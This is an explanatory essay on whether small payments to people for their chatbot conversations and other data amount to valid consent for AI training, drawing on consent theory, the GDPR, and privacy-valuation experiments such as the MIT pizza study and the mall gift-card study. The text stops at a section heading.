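# Whether small payments produce meaningful consent for AI training data and preference collection

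## What valid consent requires and how payment bears on it

AI companies train their systems on records of what people write, say and choose. They take much of this material from the public web and from their own users, and some also pay individuals for it, usually in small amounts. Whether a few dollars can buy the kind of consent that makes using someone's data legitimate depends partly on what people know and want, which economists have tested in experiments. It also depends on what consent is, which philosophers and medical ethicists have studied since the 1970s.

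Suppose a company offers a woman $5 for the past year of her chatbot conversations, which it will use to train AI models. She clicks "I agree", and the company copies the conversations and pays her. The conversations include a job application, questions about a rash, several late-night exchanges about whether to leave her husband, and an account of her sister's debts.

### How a conversation becomes training data

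A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, software runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the model gets a little better at predicting the next fragment of text. Later stages use smaller and more carefully chosen material. Developers train the model on sample conversations so that it answers in the same manner, and they use preference data, which are records of which AI answers people judged better, to make it give more answers of that kind. They could use the woman's conversations at any stage. The model could learn to predict the text of her job application, and each time she rejected a reply and asked for another, she gave a hint about which answer she preferred.

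Training spreads the influence of her conversations across numbers in the model that a vast amount of other text also shaped, so they can't be removed like files in a folder. If the company deletes its copy, a finished model stays the same. Models also sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word. This is unlikely for any one conversation, and developers can reduce the risk by removing names, but the story of a marriage may identify a couple without them.

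### What consent changes

The woman has a claim that other people keep out of her private conversations. A company that copied them without asking would wrong her. If she consents, she waives that claim, and the same copying no longer wrongs her. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* describes consent as a way for competent adults to permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. Some philosophers call this the moral "magic" of consent, a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* takes up, because the act itself has not changed. The waiver covers only a particular act under a particular description, and anything outside that description remains a wrong.

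The standard analysis, in Faden and Beauchamp's *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986), treats consent as authorisation, which is more than going along. A patient who submits to a doctor's orders as a child submits to a headmaster has not authorised anything. To authorise something, a person must act intentionally, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. She gives someone else her authority to act and takes on some responsibility for what follows.

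Valid consent, in the moral sense, is agreement by a competent person who understands what someone proposes and chooses freely, so that an act that would have wronged her no longer does. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish this from an institutional sense, in which consent is whatever satisfies the rules of a hospital or a court. In their example, a well-informed nineteen-year-old agrees to give her twin sister a kidney in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. The opposite mismatch is more common online, where a person satisfies a company's procedure by clicking even though she could not describe what she has permitted.

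### The conditions

The usual elements of valid consent are disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the act of consent itself. For data, a specified purpose and the ability to withdraw are also important.

The woman in the $5 case clearly meets the competence requirement, since she is an adult of sound mind. Faden and Beauchamp treat competence as a preliminary test of whom one may properly ask for consent. It would be harder to establish for a thirteen-year-old with the same chatbot account.

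Disclosure is what the company tells the seller, mainly to help her understand what she is agreeing to. A physician may need no explanation before undergoing a familiar procedure, and an engineer who trains language models could likewise consent to sell her chats after reading one sentence. Most sellers need more explanation. Under one legal standard in medicine, doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would find pertinent. A reasonable seller of conversations would presumably want to know whether employees will read them, whether the company may resell them and how long it will keep them.

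Philosophers disagree about how much of this she must understand. Faden and Beauchamp require substantial understanding. Others hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, so that someone who ignores a clear explanation has still consented. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* that consent can be valid even if the person has not understood everything the other side ought to have disclosed. That seems right for the $5 sale. The woman need not know how training adjusts a model's numbers, but if she does not realise that a company will train AI on her words, she authorises very little by clicking.

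A company might object that this is the wrong standard because buying data is commerce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that in most commercial dealings the law does not require either party to disclose every relevant fact or check that the other has understood, and that a person who has sold a car cannot take it back. The same entry suggests that medicine needs more demanding consent when the intervention is risky, when it touches a private area of the body, and when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and no supervisor. Applied to data, these criteria favor the medical standard for conversations about a person's marriage, when the buyer profits from consent and no review board oversees the purchase. The commercial standard would be enough for a year of recipe requests.

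The purpose also needs limits. "Training AI models" could mean one company's next chatbot or every model that any later buyer builds, and agreeing to the first does not cover the second. Broad permission is possible. For example, since 2018, US federal regulations have let people who give blood in a medical trial authorise its use in future trials without a fresh request each time, but those donors know that the permission is broad.

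A volunteer may leave a medical study at any point, but withdrawing from AI training is harder. The woman can have the company delete its copy of her conversations and leave them out of the next model, but she cannot easily remove them from the model it has already trained. In a fair offer, the company would tell her before she clicks at what point her decision becomes irreversible.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, 2016) makes most of these conditions law. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", given by a statement or other clear affirmative act, where the data subject is the person the data concern. For online services the default age of consent is sixteen, which member states may lower to thirteen. Under Article 7 a person may withdraw consent at any time, as easily as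 she gave it, although withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. Consent is also suspect under the same article if a company makes a service conditional on data that the service does not need, and under the regulation's recitals consent is not free if a person cannot refuse without detriment. Forgoing $5 is hardly such a detriment, though losing a chatbot she depends on for work might be.

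Consent is one of six lawful grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR. Another is a company's "legitimate interests", unless the person's own interests or rights override them. AI developers often rely on this ground already, though Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that the practice has been legally contentious. The European Commission has proposed to write this ground for AI training into the regulation, subject to conditions mentioned in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. National governments backed the idea on 21 October 2026, in a negotiating position announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It is not yet law, and Cornelißen expects the Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. If it passes, a company could in many cases lawfully train on the woman's conversations without asking for her consent.

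### Four complaints about a payment

People who object to cheap data deals tend to say at once that the seller had no real choice, that the money clouded her judgement, that the price was an insult, and that she had no idea what she was selling. Any of these complaints can be true without the others. Medical ethicists also run such complaints together when they discuss payments to research volunteers, and *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer* argues that these debates seldom make clear what the terms mean or how a payment causes the problem.

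*Paying Research Participants* (Largent and Fernandez Lynch, 2017) adopts a definition of coercion that requires a threat. One party proposes to violate the other's rights, or to withhold something it owes her, and she has no reasonable alternative but to comply. An offer of $5 is not coercive by this definition, because a woman who declines it is no worse off than before. But if the company holds the only copy of her conversations, which she has a right to download, and says it will erase them unless she sells, it is coercing her. Her consent is then invalid even if the price is fair, the terms are clear and she decides calmly.

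Millum and Garnett (2019), in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, defend a second sense of "coercion". On their account, a person who takes a buyer's money because every alternative is unacceptably bad, and who does not share the buyer's aims, is subject to someone else's will even though nobody has threatened her. Her consent remains valid, but the subjection harms her, and the buyer can offset that harm by paying more. Whether she is subject to it depends on how bad it would be to refuse, not on the size of the payment. For the woman in the example, $5 buys a coffee. For someone who needs it to eat tonight, it may be the only option, and cutting the offer to $1 would not make that person any freer.

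Undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it distorts a person's judgement of the risks. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, whose account Largent and Fernandez Lynch largely accept, sets four conditions: the person wants what is offered, the offer is excessive, it leads her to judge badly, and that bad judgement exposes her to a risk of serious harm. Doing something for money that one would not do for free is not enough, because every salary would then count as undue inducement. A payment of five dollars is almost certainly not excessive. If the company offered $50,000 instead, it could make no threats, explain everything and pay far more than the data are worth, and the woman might still be too focused on the money to consider what would happen if the exchanges about her husband came out during a divorce, a risk that would otherwise have led her to refuse. Evidence that payments in medical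 research have this effect is limited.

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, which can happen even when that person agrees and benefits. Suppose the woman reads and understands the terms and sensibly prefers $5 to nothing. The company expects to earn $300 from her record and offers $5 only because it knows she needs money and has no other buyer. Her consent is valid, but she can still object to how they split the gain. A low price alone does not prove exploitation. Millum and Garnett point out that a very small payment may be fair if the buyer also gains very little. One person's chats may add almost nothing to a large model, which is one reason economists disagree about a fair price for data.

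The remaining problem is ignorance. Suppose the price is fair, nobody has threatened the woman and the $5 hasn't clouded her judgment, but the terms use the phrase "improving our services" and she takes this to mean fixing bugs. If the company chose that wording so that she would misread it, it deceived her, and her consent is invalid on practically any theory. If she skipped a clear three-line notice, philosophers who require only a fair opportunity to understand the terms would still treat her consent as valid.

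Confusing these complaints leads to the wrong remedy. A higher payment can cure exploitation and might, if high enough, create undue inducement, but it doesn't remove a threat or correct a misunderstanding. People who oversee medical research worry mostly about large sums. In a survey that Millum and Garnett cite, 42% of ethics reviewers, researchers and others in the field were "very concerned" about substantial payments, while 4% were very concerned about token ones. *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants* (Abadie, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) calls this caution "payment conservatism". Largent and Fernandez Lynch think that reviewers should instead ask whether participants are paid enough, and that often they are not.

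Their point applies with more force to personal data, where the sums are much smaller. Five dollars is too little to distort most people's judgment, and it may well be too little to be fair for a year of private conversation. It also gives the seller little reason to spend an hour reading the terms, so people who are paid too little are also likely to be poorly informed about what they are selling.

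### The seller and everyone else

If the woman understood the offer, faced no pressure and got a good price, she has no complaint, but her sister might. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, a person who authorises something passes on whatever right she has, and the woman has no right to waive her sister's or husband's claim to privacy. If anything, she now shares responsibility for what the company does with the story of the debts. A model trained on data from many such sellers may also allow good guesses about people who never sold anything. Economists call this a data externality, an effect of one person's sale on people who were not party to it.

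Every paid data scheme therefore raises two questions: whether the seller still has a complaint, and whether the practice is legitimate, meaning justified to everyone it affects. The seller may have a complaint even if her consent was valid, as the underpaid woman does. The practice may be illegitimate even if every seller is content. Legitimacy also doesn't always require asking each person's permission. For example, governments change traffic rules without consulting every driver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that consent forms do little for patients in studies of anonymised health records. The main danger is a security breach, which few patients can assess, and technical safeguards, law and democratic decisions protect them better.

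### Preferences and prices

Whether the woman wanted to sell depends on which kind of preference counts. A stated preference is what people say they want when asked. She may have told a pollster last month that she would never let a company read her chats. A revealed preference is what people's choices suggest they want, and she took the $5. The gap between stated concern for privacy and readiness to give data away is called the privacy paradox. A normative preference is what a person would want if she were informed, attentive and free of irrelevant influences, such as which button was larger.

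Economists distinguish willingness to accept (WTA), the lowest payment for which a person will give something up, from willingness to pay (WTP), the most she will pay to get or keep it. The sale shows that the woman's WTA was $5 or less on that day, given what she knew. Her WTP to keep the company out is still unknown and could be very different.

Preferring something is different from consenting to it. A company that correctly predicts someone would say yes still does not have her permission, and someone who gives valid consent may regret it within a week. Preferences matter because companies can defend a data scheme by pointing to how many people took the money. That defence assumes that people who accept $5 value their privacy at less than $5. If that is true, small changes unrelated to privacy should not affect their choices. Researchers can test this by making such changes and observing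 what people do.

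## MIT students who gave their friends' email addresses for pizza

In the autumn of 2014, a student Bitcoin club at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offered every undergraduate $100 in the digital currency. Alumni put up the money, and the club hoped to get the campus using Bitcoin. Of 4,494 undergraduates, 3,108 signed up. When signing up, they rated how much they cared about privacy, named some friends and chose software to hold the currency. Researchers varied parts of the process at random, so they could compare what students said about privacy with what the students did shortly afterwards. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) concluded that people who say they care about privacy will give up private data "quite easily" for a small reward, which in this study was a pizza.

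### What the pizza bought

The researchers wanted to map friendships on campus to study how Bitcoin spread. They didn't collect contacts through Facebook because they feared that students with privacy concerns would drop out, and they expected a plain request for friends' email addresses to produce poor data. So they made the plain request to everyone, and also asked a random half of the students for the addresses in exchange for pizza.

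In the plain version, students were asked to list five friends whose Bitcoin addresses they would like to know, and were promised those addresses if the friends joined a directory. In the pizza version, students were offered a free pizza for completing a one-question survey, and were asked to list three friends to share the pizza with. Neither question mentioned a map of friendships.

Students could enter only MIT email addresses, which the researchers checked against the university's online directory. They counted a student as protecting her friends only if every address she gave was invalid, since a single invalid one could be a typo. Of the 1,543 students who were asked both without and with an offer of pizza, about 5% gave only invalid addresses without the offer and 2.5% did with it. Athey and colleagues correctly report this as a 54% decrease, but it is a drop from about 80 students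 to about 40. The other 95% had already given at least one valid address without being offered pizza.

Even this change is hard to attribute to the pizza. The pizza question was randomly assigned, but everyone who saw it was also asked the plain one, and no group was asked a second time without being offered pizza. A student who typed nonsense the first time may have had no interest in her friends' Bitcoin addresses but still have known three people she wanted to eat with. She may also have found three names less trouble than five.

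The information was not very private either. The addresses were already in an online directory, so the students mostly revealed who their friends were. To show that people regard such information as sensitive, the paper cites a survey in which 60% of consumers said they would never feel comfortable sharing their list of contacts. But the survey respondents were different people, and sharing a whole list of contacts is a bigger step than naming three friends for a campus project.

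Students who said they cared more about privacy responded to the pizza about as much as everyone else. This is limited evidence that they acted against their own preferences, because they had rated how important it was whether peers, the company behind the software or the government could track their Bitcoin payments. Someone can feel strongly about that and still be happy to name a friend. And since only about 80 students gave false addresses, the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

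A more basic problem with the experiment as a test of consent is that students may not have known what they were agreeing to. A student who names three dinner companions has agreed to share a pizza with them, but whether she has also agreed to include them in a researcher's map depends on what else the sign-up told her. Nobody asked the friends, who are in the same position as the sister in the $5 sale.

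The study took nine years to reach a journal. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) appeared in the June issue of MIS Quarterly, with Alex Moehring as a fourth author. The 2017 abstract listed three findings, the first about small incentives. The journal abstract omits that finding and lists two, both about how the sign-up presented choices and information. The project page still mentions small incentives and displays the pizza chart, so the change is not clearly a retreat. The authors give no reason for the change in either place. The new emphasis is sensible because the study's best evidence comes from the choice of software.

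### The order of a list

When MIT students signed up, they had to choose one of four Bitcoin wallets, which are programs for holding and spending the currency. The researchers shuffled the order in which the wallets were listed, a change that had nothing to do with privacy.

The wallets differ in who can see a user's payments. Bank-like wallets, such as Circle and Coinbase, pool payments, which hides them from the public. But the companies that run these wallets see each customer's identity and payments, and the government may see them too, because the companies must follow rules against money laundering. Electrum, an open-source wallet, has no company handling payments, but it records every payment on Bitcoin's public ledger under a pseudonym that analysts can sometimes trace to a person.

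When a bank-like wallet came first on the page, 78% of students chose it, compared with 65% when it came lower down. Electrum's share was 12% when it was listed first and 8% otherwise. The order was random, so differences between the students don't explain the gap. For roughly one student in eight, the position of a bank-like wallet on the page determined whether a company would see their payments. Students who had just rated the relevant kind of privacy as important were equally influenced by the order.

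Half the students also saw a table comparing the wallets on privacy, security and convenience. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2018), a set of conference slides, gives estimates that readers can use to calculate how the order affected students with and without this table.

| Privacy from | Without the table: a best wallet first | Without the table: best wallets lower | With the table: a best wallet first | With the table: best wallets lower |
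|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 73% | 56% | 82% | 74% |
| The wallet company | 38% | 19% | 19% | 12% |
| The government | 9% | 7% | 15% | 9% |

*Share of students who chose a wallet that gave the most privacy of each kind.*

The comparison table cut the effect of the order from about 18 percentage points to about 8 for privacy from the public and from the wallet company. The effect seems to have grown for privacy from the government, though the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. The table also made students much less likely to pick a wallet that hid their payments from a company, perhaps because it showed them how convenient the bank-like wallets were. Athey and colleagues conclude that "notice and choice", the policy of telling customers about data practices and letting them decide, is unlikely to be effective. Their results are more favorable to disclosure than that conclusion,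 because the information changed what students chose and made the order matter less, though it did not always move them toward privacy.

List order does not always have such an effect. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) experimented with cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask website visitors to accept tracking. They found that hiding an option behind extra clicks strongly deterred people from choosing it, while reordering the options did very little. One plausible explanation is that most internet users have dismissed hundreds of cookie banners, whereas few of the students had probably chosen a Bitcoin wallet before. Selling a year of chatbot conversations is also new to nearly everyone, so sellers' choices may be as easy to sway as the students' were.

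In the last part of the experiment, half the students read a reassuring passage about PGP, a program that encrypts messages. It described how encryption keeps out "the prying eyes of everyone from governments to Internet service providers". In this sign-up, PGP protected only the message in which a student told the organisers where to send the $100, not any payment she made later. The researchers had expected the passage to make students more careful, but it seems to have made them less careful. The share who used a service that disguises payments on the public ledger fell from 2.3% to about 1.2%. The share who avoided linking their wallet to a bank account, a link that would help the government trace them, fell from 88% to 85%.

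These differences are small. The first amounts to about ten students, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level in the 2018 estimates. This evidence looks weaker than the evidence on list order, although the journal abstract gives the two equal prominence. If the effect is real, it matters for consent, because a true statement about one safeguard led people to rely on protection they did not have. A company that buys recordings could do the same by advertising that it encrypts them without saying who will use them.

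### Two readings of the same behaviour

Athey and colleagues acknowledge that their results could support two opposite policies. If the pizza, the list order and the reassurance pushed students away from their normative preferences, people need more protection than notice and choice gives them. But the surveys may be misleading, since it takes no effort to tell a researcher that privacy is important. If the concern fades as soon as acting on it takes a little effort, choices are the better guide to what people want, and laws based on survey answers would burden companies to satisfy a wish that hardly anyone acts on.

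Stanford News (2017) presented the findings as a sign that existing safeguards are not enough. The study's 2018 slides are more mixed. They warn that surveys may be a poor basis for policy, but also refer to "multiple, potential market failures in digital privacy".

List order affected which wallet students chose, which is a problem for anyone who trusts choices over surveys. If a choice reveals what a student really wants, then what some students really want depends on whether the company-run wallet comes first. Many of the students who followed the order may have been close to indifferent, and so lost little either way. That explanation is less convincing for students who had just said that privacy from the wallet company was important to them, because they were no less likely to follow the order.

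The result undermines the inference that a student who accepted the offer showed what her privacy was worth to her. But it does not vindicate the surveys, because a rating of four out of five does not show how much convenience a student would give up for privacy. A student who wanted privacy from everyone also could not get it by picking one wallet.

### Solove's objection

Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, argues that people's attitudes to privacy do not conflict with their behaviour, because the two concern different things. Surveys usually ask about privacy in general, whereas a person in an experiment decides whether to give one piece of data to one recipient, with some expectation of how the recipient will use it. Someone who values privacy highly may still give a shop her address because she thinks the shop is unlikely to harm her.

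Solove illustrates this with a quiz in which a woman tells an online bookshop the name of her favourite book in return for $1 off. He asks whether $1 is the value she places on privacy in general, her own privacy, her personal data, or the information about that one book, and answers no each time. She has shown only that, on this occasion, she thought the risk of telling this shop was worth taking for a dollar. She would probably want a good deal more if the book were an attack on her employer and the information were going to her boss.

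The same reasoning applies to a German experiment that Solove discusses. Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch had people buy a DVD from one of two online shops. One was a euro cheaper but asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income. Nearly everyone chose the cheaper shop, although 95% had said they were interested in protecting their personal information. The experimenters described this as "an unwillingness to pay for privacy". Solove thinks it shows only that people would not pay to hide their income from a shop that had to obey European privacy law. He adds that people may sell their data so cheaply partly because they expect such laws to give them some protection. If so, the low price is a poor argument for removing that protection.

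Solove's argument fits the pizza decision very well, because a student who gave three friends' email addresses to a project at her own university did not reveal what she would charge a data broker for them. It fits the choice of wallet less well. Before choosing, the students had rated the importance of tracking by peers, companies and the government as features of a wallet, so their stated preferences were nearly as specific as the choice, but the two still did not match.

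Solove's article contains a similar case. Strahilevitz and Kugler asked people how intrusive they found the automated scanning of email in Gmail, which is free. The average rating was 7.63 out of 10, yet only about 35% would pay anything for a service without scanning, and the median among those was $15 a year. One could reasonably reply that people may find a practice intrusive and also think they should not have to pay to stop it, but this defence differs from Solove's, which contrasts general attitudes with specific choices.

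Another reply comes from the law professor James Cooper, whom Solove quotes. Cooper argues that surveys show only that privacy, like most things, has some value, while policymakers need to know what people would trade for it. Experiments can never tell them that if each choice reveals nothing beyond itself. Solove largely accepts this. He thinks privacy matters for democracy and free expression whatever price individuals put on their own data, just as someone who never votes may still value the right to vote. That makes the issue one of legitimacy, and the number of people willing to sell their data can't settle it.

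Whether a particular seller has consented is a narrower question that depends on the choice she made. The woman who sells her chats for $5 can consent to that sale as long as she understands it, even if her choice doesn't show how much she values privacy in general.

Solove doubts that she could understand it well enough. He argues that even a perfectly rational person would manage her privacy badly, because nobody can foresee how thousands of organisations will combine and analyse personal data over the years. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, similarly concludes from an online field experiment that "structural uncertainty about risk" drives the seemingly paradoxical choices. If Solove and Cofone are right, a person who accepts $5 is often guessing at the danger, and her consent is weak because she doesn't understand it. Her choice then doesn't show that she thinks little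 of privacy, or that she has weighed the danger and accepted it.

### Loan applicants who held back

In *The Value of Privacy*, Tang analysed two experiments that a Chinese online lending platform ran in 2018. The platform's customers were mostly people whom banks did not serve well. Its loans averaged 3,770 yuan (about $540) and cost about 36% a year in interest and fees. China had no official credit score, so the platform asked applicants for a lot of personal information before showing them an offer.

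The disclosure experiment involved 270,388 applicants and a questionnaire of about twenty questions. A control group had to answer all of them. For other groups, the platform dropped the question about the applicant's marital status, employer's landline number, or account on QQ (a popular messaging service), or dropped all three. In the control group, 30.76% of applicants completed the form, compared with 32.04% when all three questions were dropped. Dropping the QQ and employer questions made a difference, but dropping the marital status question had no effect.

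Tang gives two reasons to doubt that applicants gave up just because they disliked long forms. First, applicants who had answered the QQ question on the first page were less likely to give up on the second. If effort were the problem, the extra question should have tired them and made them more likely to give up. The result makes sense if the question had already driven away the people who were most sensitive about privacy. Second, the employer question deterred only applicants who had a job. An unemployed person would have more trouble finding an old employer's number, but a current employee has more to lose if a lender calls the office. Tang also checked whether people were hiding bad credit, and found that applicants who finished the shorter forms were no riskier as borrowers.

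Tang estimated the monetary value of this reluctance using a separate experiment in which the platform varied loan sizes and fees. Cutting the fee by about 900 yuan raised the share of people who took the loan by 5.4 percentage points. Removing the questions raised completion by 1.3 points, about a quarter as much, so the questions had the same effect as a fee of roughly 211 yuan. A fuller model, which accounts for people who get further through the form wanting the loan more, gives an estimate of 230 yuan, or $33. That was about 70% of an average day's pay in China.

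The change in behaviour here was not so different in size from the change at MIT, although the result looks like the opposite. The pizza coincided with a change in about 2.5 of every 100 students, and the shorter form changed what about 1.3 of every 100 applicants did. Athey and colleagues divided their change by a small starting number and got a large percentage, while Tang compared hers with the effect of a fee and got a substantial price. Neither method shows that most participants would have refused to share the data, or that most were indifferent to sharing it.

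The more useful contrast is what people had to give up and to whom. The students named friends to a project on their own campus. The borrowers had to give a high-cost lender a way to reach them and their employer, and some gave up a loan rather than do so, while the question about marital status deterred nobody. Solove's account would predict this. It also suggests that so many people accept small payments for their data partly because the possible harm is harder to imagine than a phone call to their boss.

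The borrowers who did answer were not in an ideal position to consent. Tang's estimates imply that they needed cash badly, since they cared much more about how much they received now than about how much they would repay later. Tang calculates that the QQ and employer questions reduced the platform's expected revenue from $4.88 to $4.40 per applicant, because some people abandoned their applications, and did little to lower the cost of lending. The platform had made credit conditional on data it apparently did not need, which makes consent suspect under the GDPR.

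## Shoppers who chose between a $10 anonymous card and a $12 tracked card

List order changed which of four wallets some MIT students chose, but the wallets differed in many ways and most of the students probably knew little about them. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) offered shoppers at a mall near Pittsburgh a simpler choice between two gift cards that differed only in value and privacy. They varied which card each shopper held before choosing.

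Over three weekend days, research assistants stood at the entrances of two women's clothing shops and promised arriving customers a gift card for filling in a short survey about spending money. The survey was a decoy for the real experiment, which began when a customer came out to collect her card. She printed her name on a receipt, the assistant addressed her by name, and she read a description of the cards. The researchers could link her name to her purchases if she had a $12 card, but not if she had a $10 card. The assistants avoided words such as "privacy" and "tracked", which might have revealed the experiment's purpose.

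The women were randomly assigned to four groups. One group received the anonymous card and could swap it for the tracked one, while another received the tracked card and could swap it for the anonymous one. The other two groups started without a card and read about both on a single sheet, which described the anonymous card first for one group and the tracked card first for the other. The cards were in two bins within arm's reach, so swapping took only a moment.

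| How the choice began | Took the $10 anonymous card | Took the $12 tracked card |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the anonymous card | 37 (52.1%) | 34 (47.9%) |
| Holding no card, anonymous card first on the sheet | 35 (42.2%) | 48 (57.8%) |
| Holding no card, tracked card first on the sheet | 16 (26.7%) | 44 (73.3%) |
| Holding the tracked card | 6 (9.7%) | 56 (90.3%) |

*Choices of shoppers in the four main groups.*

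The participants were 349 women, including a control group who chose between a $10 tracked card and a $12 anonymous one. In that group, 95.7% took the $12 card, which was better in both respects, so the shoppers evidently understood the task.

### Why the starting card should not matter

Let u(money, privacy) stand for how good an outcome is for a particular shopper. Whatever card she starts with, she leaves with either $10 and anonymity or $12 and tracking. If she starts with the anonymous card, she should swap it when

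u($12, tracked) > u($10, anonymous).

A woman who values anonymity at 50 cents, less than the $2 difference between the cards, should end up with the tracked card whichever one she starts with. A woman who values it at $3 should likewise end up with the anonymous card. Random assignment spreads both kinds of women evenly across the groups, so if preferences are stable, the share choosing the anonymous card should be the same in each group, apart from chance. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 52% versus 10% less than once in a thousand experiments.

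Willingness to accept can exceed willingness to pay even for a perfectly consistent person. Someone who already has her privacy is slightly better off than someone with the same money and no privacy, so she may value privacy more, as richer people often value other goods more. For small sums this effect should be tiny. The mall experiment removed it by giving $2 more to the women who started without anonymity.

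The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Shoppers who start with the anonymous card feel they would lose privacy by switching, while those who start with the tracked card feel they would lose $2. Acquisti and colleagues also mention a suggestion from the marketing scholar Shane Frederick that people may refuse to sell their privacy to signal that their dignity is not for sale, and refuse to buy it because paying would concede that they had no right to it. Some shoppers' explanations fit his account of why people refuse to sell. Women who took the anonymous card said things like "Didn't want to be linked", and only one of them mentioned an actual risk. Most who took the tracked card said it was more money.

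About 36% of the women who started with no card chose the anonymous one. Starting with the anonymous card raised that share by about 16 percentage points, and starting with the tracked card lowered it by about 26.

### What a $2 offer can measure

Nine in ten of the women given tracked cards would not pay $2 for privacy, but most of those given anonymous cards refused to sell their privacy for $2. A company could accurately report the first result and a campaign group the second, but neither result shows what privacy is worth to these women. A choice shows only whether a shopper values privacy above or below $2, and for many of the women that depended on which card they happened to receive.

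Acquisti and colleagues also estimate the ratio of willingness to accept (WTA) to willingness to pay (WTP). They assume that everyone who chose anonymity valued it at exactly $2 and everyone else valued it at nothing, which gives averages of $1.04 for WTA and $0.19 for WTP, a ratio of 5.47. An earlier review had found an average ratio of 2.92 for ordinary private goods. The comparison is weak because, under those assumptions, the ratio is just the share of one group that chose anonymity divided by the share of the other, and a price difference of $1 or $10 could have produced a very different number. The experiment establishes that the gap exists, but it is much less informative about whether the gap is unusually large for privacy.

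The sample was also limited to women at one mall, 84% of them white, with a median age of 35. "What Is Privacy Worth?" reports consistent results from survey experiments with other populations. The effect of the order of the options on the sheet fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is less certain than the effect of holding a card.

The tracked card also revealed little sensitive information. The researchers could see which shops a woman used but not what she bought, and because the purchases had not happened yet, she could pay cash for anything embarrassing. A woman who sells a year of her past chatbot conversations has no such control, because anything she said about her marriage is already in the record. Higher stakes might make people think harder and hold steadier preferences, but they might equally make people more suggestible, since the harm is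 harder to picture.

### Prices that move with the form

Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2024), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, studied more sensitive data with a much larger group. They asked 5,028 American Facebook users for the lowest price at which they would share five things with researchers and advertisers: their profile page, posts, likes, lists of friends and followers, and answers to the study's own survey. Each participant answered yes or no to a list of prices and then typed an exact figure. For a randomly chosen 2% of participants, one answer would be binding. A computer would draw an offer between $0 and $95, and the sale would go ahead if the offer at least matched the participant's figure. This rewards honesty within that range, because participants who understate their price may have to sell for less than they want, and those who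 overstate it may miss an offer they would have accepted.

The researchers varied two features of the form. The list of prices ran either from $0 to $50 or from $50 to $100, and the form had "yes", "no" or neither preselected. Participants could change any selection and type any figure, and they knew that the list did not affect the offer. Even so, the lower list reduced their valuations by about 37%. Preselecting "yes" reduced them by about 22% compared with preselecting "no". Data markets that show sellers a suggested price could similarly influence how sellers value their data.

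Their answers were not arbitrary, since people asked the most for their lists of friends and the least for their survey answers, and wanted more for a long history of posts than for a short one. The low prices also did not lower everyone's demands. The share of answers refusing to sell at any price was 21.2% with the low list and 15.5% with the high one. Some people may have taken the low prices as an insult, though the paper also suggests that refusing outright was easier than working out a figure far above the list.

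The design of the form also changed who sold their data. Younger, poorer and less educated participants tended to ask for less money, and the design affected them more. A company that picks the form that collects the most data may therefore get even more of it from these groups. Lin and Strulov-Shlain treat this mainly as a problem for the company, which ends up with an unrepresentative sample. It is also a problem for the sellers, because a form that lowers asking prices hurts the poorest people most. Lin and Strulov-Shlain regard the experiment as a proof of concept and do not expect the exact percentages to hold elsewhere.

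If people can rank their data sensibly but their prices shift easily, the difficulty may lie in putting a price on privacy. Lee and Weber (2025) studied the two skills separately in *Revealed Privacy Preferences*. Participants repeatedly chose how many strangers would see reports on their intelligence and their body composition, trading exposure of one against exposure of the other. Roughly, a participant was consistent if her choices never implied contradictory preferences between two arrangements, and 63% were consistent. Participants then put prices on sharing the reports, and only a third of them were consistent in both tasks. Those who had contradicted themselves when choosing also made more expensive mistakes when pricing. In a paid data scheme, people have to do the pricing, which is the task they find harder.

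### Students who gave their income for nothing

The DVD experiment that Solove discusses seems to show the opposite, since nearly all buyers told a shop their income to save a euro. Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2010), in *Unwillingness to pay for privacy*, showed 225 Berlin students order forms from two branches of the same retailer side by side. In the first version, the cheaper branch asked for income and full date of birth, while the more expensive one asked for favourite colour and year of birth. Of the 42 buyers, 39 chose the cheaper branch.

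The students' choices are harder to explain in a second version of the experiment, where both branches charged the same price. Fifteen students bought from the branch that asked for their income, though they gained nothing by doing so, and seventeen bought from the branch that asked for their favourite colour. Eight of the fifteen said afterwards that they were less willing to give their income than their favourite colour, and all thirteen who gave a clear answer about the branch's privacy practices were dissatisfied, so their choices may not have reflected their preferences. The questionnaire may have prompted the complaint, and 32 purchases is a small sample. But these students could have avoided something they said they disliked without paying more, and they did not. Perhaps they filled in the form without thinking much about the information they were giving. If so, the 39 students who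 saved a euro may not have been weighing their privacy against the money either.

A later experiment gave a different result. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Privacy economics*, Preibusch describes how he and two colleagues sold cinema tickets to people in Berlin. When one seller demanded a mobile phone number and charged 50 cents less, 29% of buyers paid the extra 50 cents to keep their number private. Only 9% paid to avoid marketing emails. When prices were equal, 62% to 83% chose the seller that asked for less information. The number of people who pay for privacy therefore depends on the information and the setting.

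### Ordinary purchases are framed too

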